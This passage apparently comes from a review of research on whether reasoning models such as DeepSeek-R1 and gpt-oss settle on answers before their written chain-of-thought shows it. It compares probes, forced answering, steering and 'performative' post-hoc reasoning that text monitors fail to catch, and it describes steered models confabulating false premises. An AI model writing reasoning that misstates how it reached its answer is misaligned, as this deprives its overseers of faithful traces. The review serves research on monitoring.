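If easy questions lead to early answers, a model that finds the same questions harder should settle on its answers later. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU with four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They did not use GPQA because it was so hard for the smaller models that they kept choosing particular options, which would have made any prediction meaningless. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the whole trace, rose with model size, from 55% for the 1.5B model to 64% for 7B, 72% for 14B, 73% for 32B and 88%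 for the full DeepSeek-R1.

The gap between the probe and the monitor was also smaller in the smaller models, particularly in the first half of the trace, which fits the idea that they needed the reasoning to reach an answer. Comparing models on the same questions is a useful check on the comparison between MMLU and GPQA, where the questions differ. In the full DeepSeek-R1, the gap was large at first but closed faster than in the small models, as the monitor reading the text soon caught up with the probe.

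Part of the trend may come from the probes, however. For the 14B model, the probes at most layers failed to predict the answer, and the 32B results were uneven across layers. The researchers suspect unstable training. If the probes for these models were worse, they would detect answers later regardless of when the models settled on them. The distilled models also differ from DeepSeek-R1 in more than size, since DeepSeek built them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

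Forced answering did worst in these models. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the probe outperformed it throughout the trace. In the 14B and 32B models, the two methods were about equally accurate in the first half of the trace, but in the second half forced answering became less accurate while the probe did not. Someone using only forced answers would have concluded that these models were becoming less settled on an answer as they reasoned.

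The researchers suggest that an interrupted model may rely too heavily on whatever it is computing at that moment, and give a plausible answer instead of the one it would end with. Step 9 of the train example may be a case of this, since the forced answer was D although most continuations still ended in B. If they are right, a forced answer that differs from the final one is poor evidence that the model had not settled.

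Forced answering therefore probably errs toward missing early answers in closed models. An early answer that matches the final one is informative, but when forcing doesn't produce a match, a probe might still have found the answer. Developers do not usually publish the size of their closed models, but the leading ones are surely closer in ability to DeepSeek-R1 than to its 7B version, and forcing worked better in that range. The MMLU results for gpt-oss-120b show that forcing can do worse than a probe in a large model too.

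### Changes of course in the text

Reasoning traces often contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". If models wrote these long after settling on an answer, the phrases would mislead anyone who reads traces for signs of doubt. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark three kinds of step: backtracking (correcting an earlier step), realization (a new insight that changes direction) and reconsideration (questioning earlier reasoning). They told it to mark only genuine changes of course, and then compared the traces in which the probe stayed at 90% or above with all the others.

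| Marked steps, per step of reasoning | Probe always at 90% or above | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek-R1, realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-R1, backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all three | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss-120b, all three | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Changes of course were about half as common in the high-confidence traces, which supports the view that they tend to reflect real uncertainty. But the rates don't support the stronger claim in the study's abstract, that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probes show large shifts. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that the high-confidence traces supplied about 28% of all steps and about 15% of all changes of course. For gpt-oss-120b, the same calculation gives about 10%. The comparison group is also broader than the abstract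 suggests, because it includes, for example, any trace that started at 85% and never moved.

Question difficulty could produce the same pattern. On an easy question, a model is more likely to be confident from the start and has less to reconsider. The rates would then differ between the two groups even if no individual "wait" were related to a change in the hidden states.

A better test is whether the text changes course at about the same time as the probe's prediction. The researchers defined a probe shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading option from one step to the next, then looked for steps marked as changes of course within the next ten. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one, but not on GPQA. Conversely, a change of course in the text did little to predict a probe shift on either benchmark.

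The results for gpt-oss-120b are harder to interpret. On MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59% of probe shifts and appeared in 35% of the stretches without a shift, but on GPQA marked steps were less common after a shift. Boppana and colleagues also report signs that this model's marked steps came before its probe shifts on both tests, as though writing the doubt had helped cause the shift. But the patterns changed substantially when they used a different window or size of shift, and they conclude that individual marked steps have no consistent relationship to probe shifts.

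### Two questions, two kinds of trace

The researchers examined two examples in detail. One is the question about the "New World Order", on which the probe's prediction stayed steady throughout. The other asks what Python 3 would output for a line of code meant to print the first item of a tuple, a list-like object, but written without parentheses after "print". Python 2 would output the item, "abcd", but Python 3 gives an error because the parentheses are missing.

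At the start of this trace, the probe leaned toward B, the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model began discussing the difference between the two versions of Python. The probe moved to C at around the same point, and the trace ended at C. Boppana and colleagues describe this as genuine reasoning because the text and the probe changed together.

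This example also shows that a 90% reading guarantees little, because for much of the trace the probe confidently predicted an answer that the model later rejected. The researchers had trained the probe to predict the final answer, but here it seems to have followed the option that the trace currently favored. Han and colleagues raise a related objection, that a probe may read the option a model is about to write. If the model had stopped at B, all the earlier reasoning would have looked as if it was written after the decision.

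### How many tokens early stopping saves

One way to stop a trace early is to end it as soon as the probe's probability for the leading option passes a threshold, and take that option as the answer. Unlike the early stopping that Zhang and colleagues tested, this does not require an answer to have appeared in the text. Accuracy in this experiment is measured against the correct answer.

Boppana and colleagues report in their abstract that stopping early saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. The body of the paper has different figures for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA. In both cases the model kept 97% of its original accuracy.

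Boppana and colleagues' summary on Goodfire's website explains most of the difference. It lists these results, with the DeepSeek-R1 figures at the 95% threshold:

| Model and test | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |

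The abstract's 30% for GPQA is therefore close to the result at the strict threshold, and its "up to" is misleading because the looser threshold saved 50%. The strict threshold saved only 68% on MMLU, so the abstract's 80% must come from a looser one, with some further loss of accuracy. The abstract's two figures probably belong to different settings.

The accuracy figures are percentages of the original score, which makes a loss look smaller than it does when counted in questions. If DeepSeek-R1 had originally answered 90% of the 528 MMLU questions correctly, keeping 96.7% of that score would mean about 16 more wrong answers. The apparent gain on GPQA, 100.8%, amounts to about one of the 157 questions.

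On GPQA the gpt-oss-120b probe was also overconfident, so a threshold chosen on MMLU would stop some traces too soon. Even a well-calibrated probe is wrong one time in ten when it is 90% confident. On the Python question, for example, a 90% threshold would have stopped the trace at the wrong answer.

### What "performative" means here

Boppana and colleagues use "performative" to describe a mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its apparent internal state, and their summary states that they do not mean to ascribe deception. They count reasoning as performative when a probe or a forced answer identifies the model's final option before the text gives a monitor enough to name it. The measure also depends on the monitor's instructions to be cautious, and a model with no intentions could still score high.

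Boppana and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as cooperative, meaning that speakers try to be truthful and relevant, to say as much as is needed and no more, and to be clear. They argue that rewarding right answers happens to encourage truth and relevance, because false or irrelevant steps tend to lead to wrong answers, but does nothing to encourage brevity or clarity. This would explain why traces usually stay on topic and are rarely plainly false, but run on long after the answer is available. They concede that the explanation is less helpful when a model writes a justification for an answer it reached for some other reason.

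They also point out that continuing to reason while already confident can be rational if only accuracy matters. In the Python trace, for example, the steps after the 90% reading corrected the answer. Text that looks unnecessary on most questions may still be worth writing if it occasionally leads to a correction. A researcher would need to know what would have happened without that text to call it a performance on any one question.

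The term comes from *Performative Thinking?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues about the weak link between the length of a trace and the difficulty of the problem. Kambhampati's group has since objected to describing traces as thought at all. It presented a position paper titled "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces" at the same 2026 conference as *Reasoning Theater*, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The objection also applies to words such as "belief" and "knows" in the probe literature. In the experiments on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, a "belief" is the probability that a probe or a forced answer assigns to an option.

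## Does the early answer determine the final one?

Boppana and colleagues could read DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer from its hidden states long before it appeared in the trace. But an answer that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model writes next. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene in a run by pushing the hidden states toward another answer, copying them into a different run, or cutting or altering the text of the trace, and then check whether the final answer changes.

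### Steering toward the opposite answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. They used two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. All five are instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models.

The four tasks had yes-or-no answers. The models judged whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism, whether a statement followed from a few premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

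Cox and colleagues recorded the hidden state at that last colon for 500 training questions per task. They then subtracted one average from another:

w = (average state before a "yes") − (average state before a "no")

The score for a new question was the cosine similarity between its hidden state and w. This difference-of-means probe is too simple to work out an answer itself. On 500 test questions per task, its AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 model-task pairs. It was weakest on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), the task where reasoning helped the models most.

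The researchers then used w to steer the models. At the layer where the probe worked best, they replaced every hidden state h after the prompt with

h + αw

where α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". They raised the strength in steps of 2, up to 20. They steered only questions that the model had answered correctly, and always toward the wrong answer.

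Any large enough push can disrupt a model, so Cox and colleagues also pushed in random directions, perpendicular to w and of the same length. Strong random pushes changed about half of the answers, as would happen if the model were guessing between two options. Pushes along w changed more answers than random ones for every model and task. The gap was widest for the largest Gemma and Qwen models, mainly because random pushes rarely changed their answers. Strong pushes also produced many replies without a readable answer, so most tests stopped short of the maximum strength.

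### What steered models write

Steering often changed the reasoning as well as the answer. In one example about Lionel Messi, the unsteered model began with a true statement and answered correctly. The steered model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. Cox and colleagues use the term confabulation for cases like this, where the model states something false that supports the new answer. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow. One model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

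The researchers use these two patterns to defend their interpretation of w as the model's early answer. Confabulation suggests that steering has not simply broken the model, since it can still build an argument. Non-entailment suggests that the answer can change without the written reasoning changing first.

However, most of the steered text fitted neither pattern. GPT-5-mini sorted the replies, then sorted a random sample of 200 again as a consistency check. In the first round, it had put 47 of those 200 under confabulation, 40 under non-entailment, and 108 under a category for reasoning that had false premises and also failed to support its conclusion. Replies in this last category became more common as the steering grew stronger, which looks more like damage than a clean swap of one answer for another.

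The non-entailment cases have another possible explanation. Steering stayed on while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have biased the choice of "yes" or "no" directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the answer phrase to separate the two effects. They also found that, for some tasks, w pointed toward words such as "impossible", so it may represent a general impression of the sentence rather than a decision about what to reply.

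Their one test of a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, gave a much weaker result. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronisms task, and even there steering flipped few answers, hardly more than random pushes did. The researchers suspect that reasoning models depend more on the text of the trace and less on the answer they lean toward at the start, although a different steering method might have worked better. This experiment therefore offers little evidence that an early answer controls the final one in the models whose traces people want to monitor.

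### Whether new reasoning can overturn an early answer

Cox and colleagues also directly changed the written reasoning behind 50 correct answers for each model and task. In one version, they replaced it with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 changed it as little as possible so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Probe AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
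|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On the anachronisms task, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and removing the reasoning rarely changed that answer. But misleading reasoning overturned more than half of the answers in every model, so the early answer was a default that later text could still change. On the social acceptability task, the probe was just as accurate, but the early answer was harder to overturn.

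The ellipsis test probably understates how much the models needed their reasoning. On logical deduction, reasoning raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen from 72% to 83%, so at least an eighth of its correct answers should have depended on it. Yet the ellipsis changed none of the 50 correct answers the researchers sampled. They note that the prompt still contained four worked examples with full reasoning, which may have helped the model answer.

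### Copying hidden states into a run without reasoning

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used a different intervention, activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. They ran two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 tasks. They gave each model every question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer.

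They copied a late-layer hidden state from each token of the worked solution over the one at the end of the answer-only prompt, and let the model continue. If the model answered correctly, they labeled the state "recovering". On average, 17% of the states were recovering for Llama and 28% for Qwen. With the answer-only prompt alone, Llama answered 46% of questions correctly and Qwen 52%, so copying in an arbitrary state usually made the model worse.

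The researchers next averaged the recovering states from each question and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. Turning the answer-only run's hidden state to point in that direction raised mean accuracy to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen. Step-by-step reasoning reached 69% and 77% and used about ten times as many tokens.

These figures don't show that the method can bypass the reasoning, because building each direction requires the correct answer. For a yes-or-no question, some copied states may produce "yes" and others "no". The answer key determines which group to average, so the direction will tend to produce the right reply even if the model had settled on the wrong one. An average direction for a whole task, which can't encode the answer to a particular question, left accuracy at 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. Training a model to predict the direction from the answer-only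 prompt didn't improve accuracy either.

The patching shows that a single hidden state can change the answer without the text that produced that state. It doesn't show when the model settled on its answer, because the states that recover it come from anywhere in the worked solution, even after the answer is stated. On GSM8K arithmetic, the patched Llama still wrote about 39 tokens per question, mostly short calculations, and scored about as well as with full step-by-step reasoning.

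### Finding the sentence where the answer appears

Most of the experiments on reasoning models intervene on the text. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) used forced answering to look for the sentence in a model's reasoning that settles its answer. It tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on MATH problems, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

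They split each trace into sentences, forced an answer after each one, and recorded the answer and the model's confidence. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the gain from that sentence is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain in pᵢ, which Scalena and colleagues define in two slightly different ways. Their main formula uses the probability of whichever answer is currently most likely, while their appendix describes the probability of the first token of the eventual answer. The appendix definition fits their use of the boundary better, because under the main formula a sudden jump toward a wrong guess could also count as commitment.

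In gpt-oss-20b, confidence was usually near its starting or final level and rarely in between. Across 3,119 traces, the largest gain in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually accounted for most of the increase. That sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the test, but only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma's. The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters more than the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues stressed difficulty.

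These percentages apply only to selected traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model could already give the right answer without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in that answer by less than 0.5. Confidence therefore rises by at least 0.5 over each remaining trace, though not necessarily in one sentence. Because of this selection, the results don't show how often the model has the right answer from the start.

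### Altering the numbers before and after the boundary

To test whether the text on each side of the boundary affects the answer, the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. They randomly selected a share of the number tokens and shifted each up or down by one to five. In one version, they cut the trace off at the boundary and altered numbers before it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. They then forced an answer and compared it with the original.

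| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, altered before the boundary | Same answer, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly mattered more, but the two versions differed in more than the position of the errors. The model could still read undamaged reasoning when the errors came after the boundary, but had only damaged reasoning to read when they came before it. The earlier text may also already contain the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers, so changing a number in that text could change the answer the model copies.

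The later text can change the answer, though it usually agrees with it and so leaves it alone. At 50%, the altered later text changed 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues overstate the case when they call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. They add that it may have uses that a forced answer would not reveal, such as preparing the model for follow-up questions.

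The wording of a trace gave little indication of where the boundary was. Sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" were about as common after the boundary as before it. Boppana and colleagues found a difference, but they compared whole traces and counted only actual changes of direction in the reasoning, while this count included every sentence that opened with such a word.

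### Stopping at the boundary

Forcing an answer after every sentence is too slow for everyday use, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to recognize the boundary from hidden states. After each sentence, the probe classifies the model as having no clear answer yet, a temporary guess or its final answer. They stopped the trace once the probe had predicted "final answer" for two sentences in a row.

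On MATH, this saved a median of 35% of the reasoning tokens for gpt-oss-20b, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for Gemma. The paper's abstract gives the maximum saving as 55%, but its conclusion gives it as 35%.

Stopping early saved tokens for gpt-oss-20b but lowered its accuracy. With full traces, it solved 80% of the MATH problems. Stopping at the first "final answer" kept 89% of that score, a loss of about nine points, and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five in a row kept 98% of the score but saved only 26%. Waiting for two in a row gave results between these.

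The probe was trained only on MATH problems and did poorly on the logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and only 6% of the tokens were saved. It still did better than cutting every trace after a fixed share of its length, which lowered accuracy on MATH to 57%. The probe detects something about the individual trace, but it often stops at the wrong place. For Qwen3-14B, it stopped too early in 21% of traces on at least one of the unfamiliar tests.

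### When the answer forms and when the text states it

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model reaches the correct answer internally with when its text states it. They tested nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens converts the hidden states of earlier layers into next-token probabilities the same way the model converts those of its last layer. They counted the model as committed whenever this gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3.

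This internal signal agreed with the text on 61.9% of steps on average, where agreement means that both had reached the correct answer or neither had. Agreement varied more by benchmark than by model. It ranged from 4% for one model on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, to 92% for another on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Li and colleagues sorted the disagreements into overlapping categories. The largest, "confabulated steps", made up 58% of the 168,302 cases they counted. At these steps, the text and the internal signal disagree while the signal hardly changes. The researchers interpret them as reasoning written after the model had committed to an answer. Part of their evidence is that the signal barely moves at 90% of these steps, but a barely moving signal is part of the category's definition.

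Their interventions are better evidence. Replacing the text of steps that fell only into this category changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighboring or random steps did more harm. In another test, they removed the direction of the correct answer from the hidden states and checked whether the model's answer switched between right and wrong. The highest switch rate was 55%, for a distilled 32B DeepSeek-R1 on ProsQA, but it comes from only 20 questions, and the researchers reported the intervention strength that had the largest effect.

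They also found that agreement between text and signal tended to be lower where step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and benchmark). Much of this correlation comes from one benchmark, ProsQA, so it may not hold generally. If it does, a trace can be necessary for the answer and still be a poor guide to when the answer formed.

### One trace, five commitment points

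In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and placed the commitment point at the last change in the forced answer. Forced answers often change for a few sentences and then change back, which happened about twice per trace for Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions. The researchers therefore also used a smoothed measure, which counts a new answer only once it has lasted for a set number of sentences.

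In *Drop the Act* (2026), Parekh and Goyal instead define commitment as the first step where the forced answer is correct, even if later forced answers are wrong. Scalena and colleagues use the largest jump, and Li and colleagues use an internal threshold, bringing the total to five definitions.

Suppose a model answers the train question again, in ten steps. B (120 km/h) is still correct, and D (144 km/h) is a plausible wrong answer. All the figures are invented.

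| After step | Content of the step | Forced answer | Forced probability of B | Internal probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no reasoning) | C | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1 | Restates the question | C | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2 | Gets a journey time of 2.5 hours | B | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Asks whether the stop counts | C | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Subtracts the stop | D | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 5 | Gets 144 km/h | D | 0.10 | 0.31 |
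| 6 | Returns to "whole journey" and 2.5 hours | B | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 7 | Gets 120 km/h and names B | B | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 8 | Wonders if the question meant moving speed | D | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 9 | Rejects that reading | B | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 10 | Confirms B | B | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The five definitions give five different commitment points:

| Definition | Commitment point | Steps after it |
|---|---|---|
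| Internal probability of the correct answer first passes 0.3 | Step 1 | 9 |
| First correct forced answer | Step 2 | 8 |
| Largest jump in the forced probability of the final answer | Step 6 | 4 |
| Last change in the forced answer, smoothed over two steps | Step 7 | 3 |
| Last change in the forced answer | Step 9 | 1 |

Between 10% and 90% of this trace could therefore count as written after the decision, depending on which commitment point is used. The two earliest points are hard to defend here, because the model went on to calculate 144 km/h and would have answered D if stopped at step 4 or 5. The largest jump falls where the model returns to the right reading of the question, but it ignores the brief flip at step 8. The last change accounts for that flip, but lets it move the commitment point by several steps. Scalena and colleagues found no comparable dip after the boundary in the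 traces they kept.

The definitions would differ even more if the trace had ended at D. The first two depend on the correct answer, so they would still place commitment at steps 1 and 2, for an answer the model eventually rejected. The other three depend on the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct.

Published figures vary in the same way. Datta and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at medium effort on math problems and found that 25% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change in the raw forced answers, or 28% when those answers were smoothed. Scalena and colleagues ran the same model at medium effort and found that 32% to 57% came after the largest jump, depending on the test. Part of this gap may come from the traces they excluded.

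Averages over different tasks can also mislead. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. These figures combine four kinds of task. The forced answer changed at least once on 81% of math problems, but on only 2% of questions where the model had to choose a software tool.

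Of the five definitions, outsiders could most easily apply the ones that use the forced answer alone.

### Training models to stop after committing

The choice of definition matters more when developers use it to train a model. Parekh and Goyal wanted to discourage text written after the commitment point, so they labeled each step of a base model's traces by whether it came after the first correct forced answer. They trained a probe on these labels and then kept it fixed.

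During reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each problem. A separate, unchanged copy of the base model processed each attempt, and the probe scored that copy's hidden states. If the average score was at or above a threshold, the attempt received no reward, even if its answer was right. Because the probe used only the copy's hidden states, the model in training could not evade it by changing its own activations, only by writing differently.

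The experiments used distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Parekh and Goyal report that the filter cut such text, which they call "theater", by 11% to 100% on four tasks. The 100% cut was on GSM8K, where flagged traces fell from three in 500 to none. On MMLU-Redux, they fell from eight to four. The result on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is more substantial, with flagged traces falling from 35 in 131 to 10. On the fourth task, choosing and calling tools, the flagged share fell from 53% to 47%.

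These counts come from the same probe that shaped the training. As a check, GPT-4.1 judged 100 LiveCodeBench traces per model without access to the probe's scores. It rated 73% as free of such text after the filtered training and 49% after ordinary training. Penalizing length instead made the traces shorter but raised the probe's count, so the filter did more than shorten them.

The effect on accuracy is unclear. During training, the filtered model's best LiveCodeBench score was 37%, compared with 30% for the ordinary one. But when the final models took their most likely token at every step, the filtered model solved 24 of the 131 problems and the ordinary one solved 28. That difference could easily be chance, and Parekh and Goyal ran each version of the training only once.

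They argue that the method preserves self-correction, because mistakes and repairs made before the first correct answer don't count as theater. But this doesn't protect repairs made after that answer. In the ten-step trace, the probe's training labels would mark everything after step 2 as theater, including step 6, where the model recovered from the wrong answer.

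## Probes that read the next word instead of the final answer

Han and colleagues suggest that an answer probe may pick up the next word instead of a decision. Just before a trace names an option, the hidden state has to contain whatever the model needs to write that name, and a probe that reads the state at that moment may be detecting this information. This would be a simpler explanation of the probe's prediction than the usual one, that the model has settled on that option.

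In the 20-step train example, the model considers 144 km/h (option D) at step 9 but ends at B. At the token before "D", a probe that picks up the next word would output D, and the model would seem to have switched answers. Just before B appears in step 4, the same probe would output B, and the model would seem to have settled. The second output would be correct only because the next word there happens to be the final answer.

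### Two probes at the same token

Han and colleagues separated the two signals with DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles in which a model applies rules to choose one of several candidates. They turned thinking off for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and asked both models to write out their reasoning before answering. They kept the runs that ended in the right answer but in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one in its reasoning. They trained two probes on the hidden state one token before the first wrong name. The next-mention probe had to predict the wrong candidate about to appear, and the answer probe had to predict the final answer.

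Both probes have the same form. For each candidate k, they compute

sₖ = (Ux) · (Vaₖ)

where x is the hidden state, aₖ is the model's own vector for candidate k, and U and V are learned matrices that shrink each vector to four numbers. With only 20,480 learned weights for Qwen, the probe is probably too small to solve the puzzles itself.

Chance is 1/K for the answer probe and 1/(K − 1) for the next-mention probe, where K is the number of candidates. The emission gap compares how far each probe beats its own chance level, averaged over puzzles:

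emission gap = [accuracy on next mention − mean of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − mean of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

Han and colleagues report 0.696. Their figures are medians over three probe training runs with different random seeds, and the median of a difference may not exactly equal the difference between two medians.

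| Model and puzzles | Runs | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.511 |

The last row comes from a public set of logic puzzles and is weaker evidence. Only 61 runs on these puzzles named a wrong candidate first, so the researchers used the first wrong mention in every run, even if the reasoning had already named the right answer.

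On DecisionDepth the answer probe scored slightly better than chance, 22.1% for Qwen and 24.0% for Llama, but it may not have found any trace of the answer. The candidate the model is about to name is easy to read from the hidden state and is never the answer. A probe that learned only to rule out that candidate and guess among the rest would score slightly higher, about 23.4% for Qwen and 24.4% for Llama.

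The next-mention signal was present before the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next token. In Qwen, the probe for the next mention reached 90.6% at layer 20 of 32, while the probe for the final answer stayed near chance at every layer tested.

The final answer became readable to the probe just before the model wrote it. Sixteen tokens before Qwen's conclusion first named the answer, the answer probe scored 18.2%, which is chance. It scored 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then dropped to 38.9% two tokens after. This quick drop suggests that the peak did not reflect a settled decision.

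### Whether the probe could have missed the answer

To check whether the answer probe could detect an answer, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to each hidden state and retrained the probe. For Qwen, the probe scored 97.5% with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at about a thirtieth, still above the 22.1% it scored with no vector added. If Qwen's hidden states held the answer in this form, the signal was therefore weaker than about a thirtieth of full strength. For Llama, the same comparison allows a signal between a thirtieth and a tenth. On the logic puzzles, the probe missed a signal added at a tenth of full strength, so its failure to find the answer there is weak evidence that the hidden states lacked it.

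The check covers only answers encoded the way the researchers planted them, and a model could store its answer in a form this probe cannot find. Larger probes did no better on states from before the reasoning began. As the researchers increased probe size to 6.3 million weights, accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new puzzles never exceeded 19.3%, and chance was 17.6%.

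Because Han and colleagues trained the two probes separately, the results show that the hidden state contains the next name and, as far as the probe can detect, not the answer. They do not show that an ordinary answer probe, trained on whole traces, would output the next name instead of the answer.

### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a reasoning model and got the opposite result. They had Qwen3-8B answer MMLU questions with thinking on, and used the attention probe from Boppana and colleagues. They now defined the next mention as the first option letter in the following 64 tokens. They tested every position where that letter differed from the model's final answer, and included wrong answers as well as right ones. They had fixed the rules before generating the data.

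At layer 22, across 467 questions, the answer probe beat its baseline, which always guessed the most common letter, by 62.8 percentage points, and the next-mention probe beat its own baseline by 23.0 points. The difference was similar at layer 31.

Later checks suggest that the answer probe was reading something real:

- On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5%, so it was not solving the questions itself.
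- Before the trace had named any option, the probe was still 40.2 points above its baseline.
- Repeating the most recently named letter beat the baseline by only 17.5 points, so the probe was not just copying recent text.

The direction of the difference is more informative than its size, because the next mention is harder to predict. It keeps changing during a trace, while the final answer stays the same.

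Han and colleagues cannot tell what reversed the order, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed at once. They tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by testing Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both DecisionDepth and MMLU under one protocol. On DecisionDepth the next-mention probes did not train reliably for either model, so the researchers could not validly compare the tasks.

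On MMLU, probes of Qwen3.5-4B also read the final answer more strongly than the next word, by 35.6 points at layer 19. The same model had the largest gap in the opposite direction on DecisionDepth, so the choice of model probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers treat the MMLU result as exploratory because they wrote its protocol after an earlier training check had failed.

One possible cause is distance. The DecisionDepth probes read the state one token before a name, while the MMLU probes could be up to 64 tokens away. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict later words in ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. If the same holds in reasoning traces, the next-mention probe was at a disadvantage at most of the MMLU positions.

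The other is the kind of task. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict the final answer on 12 tasks. In one of them, Parity, the model must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. For Qwen3-32B, the probe's probability for the final answer was 51% after the model had counted the second-last digit and 94% after the last. The running count does not settle the answer until the last digit, so there may be no answer to read earlier. On MMLU and commonsense questions, the probes' accuracy rose within the first few tokens. But on almost every task, their early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave with reasoning off, and Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a coarse gist rather than a plan.

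DecisionDepth resembles Parity in this respect. Without written reasoning, Llama's accuracy on it was 17.8%, the same as guessing, so an answer probe would find no answer midway through the reasoning because the model had not yet worked one out.

Han and colleagues also tested a distilled 7B DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions, with a probe limited to the last 64 tokens. The results repeated the DecisionDepth pattern, with 79.4% accuracy for the next option and 30.3% for the final one. They do not count this as support, because a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 42.6%, above the one-third expected by chance. Models tend to discuss the options in order, so a probe can partly predict the next letter without reading anything specific from the hidden state.

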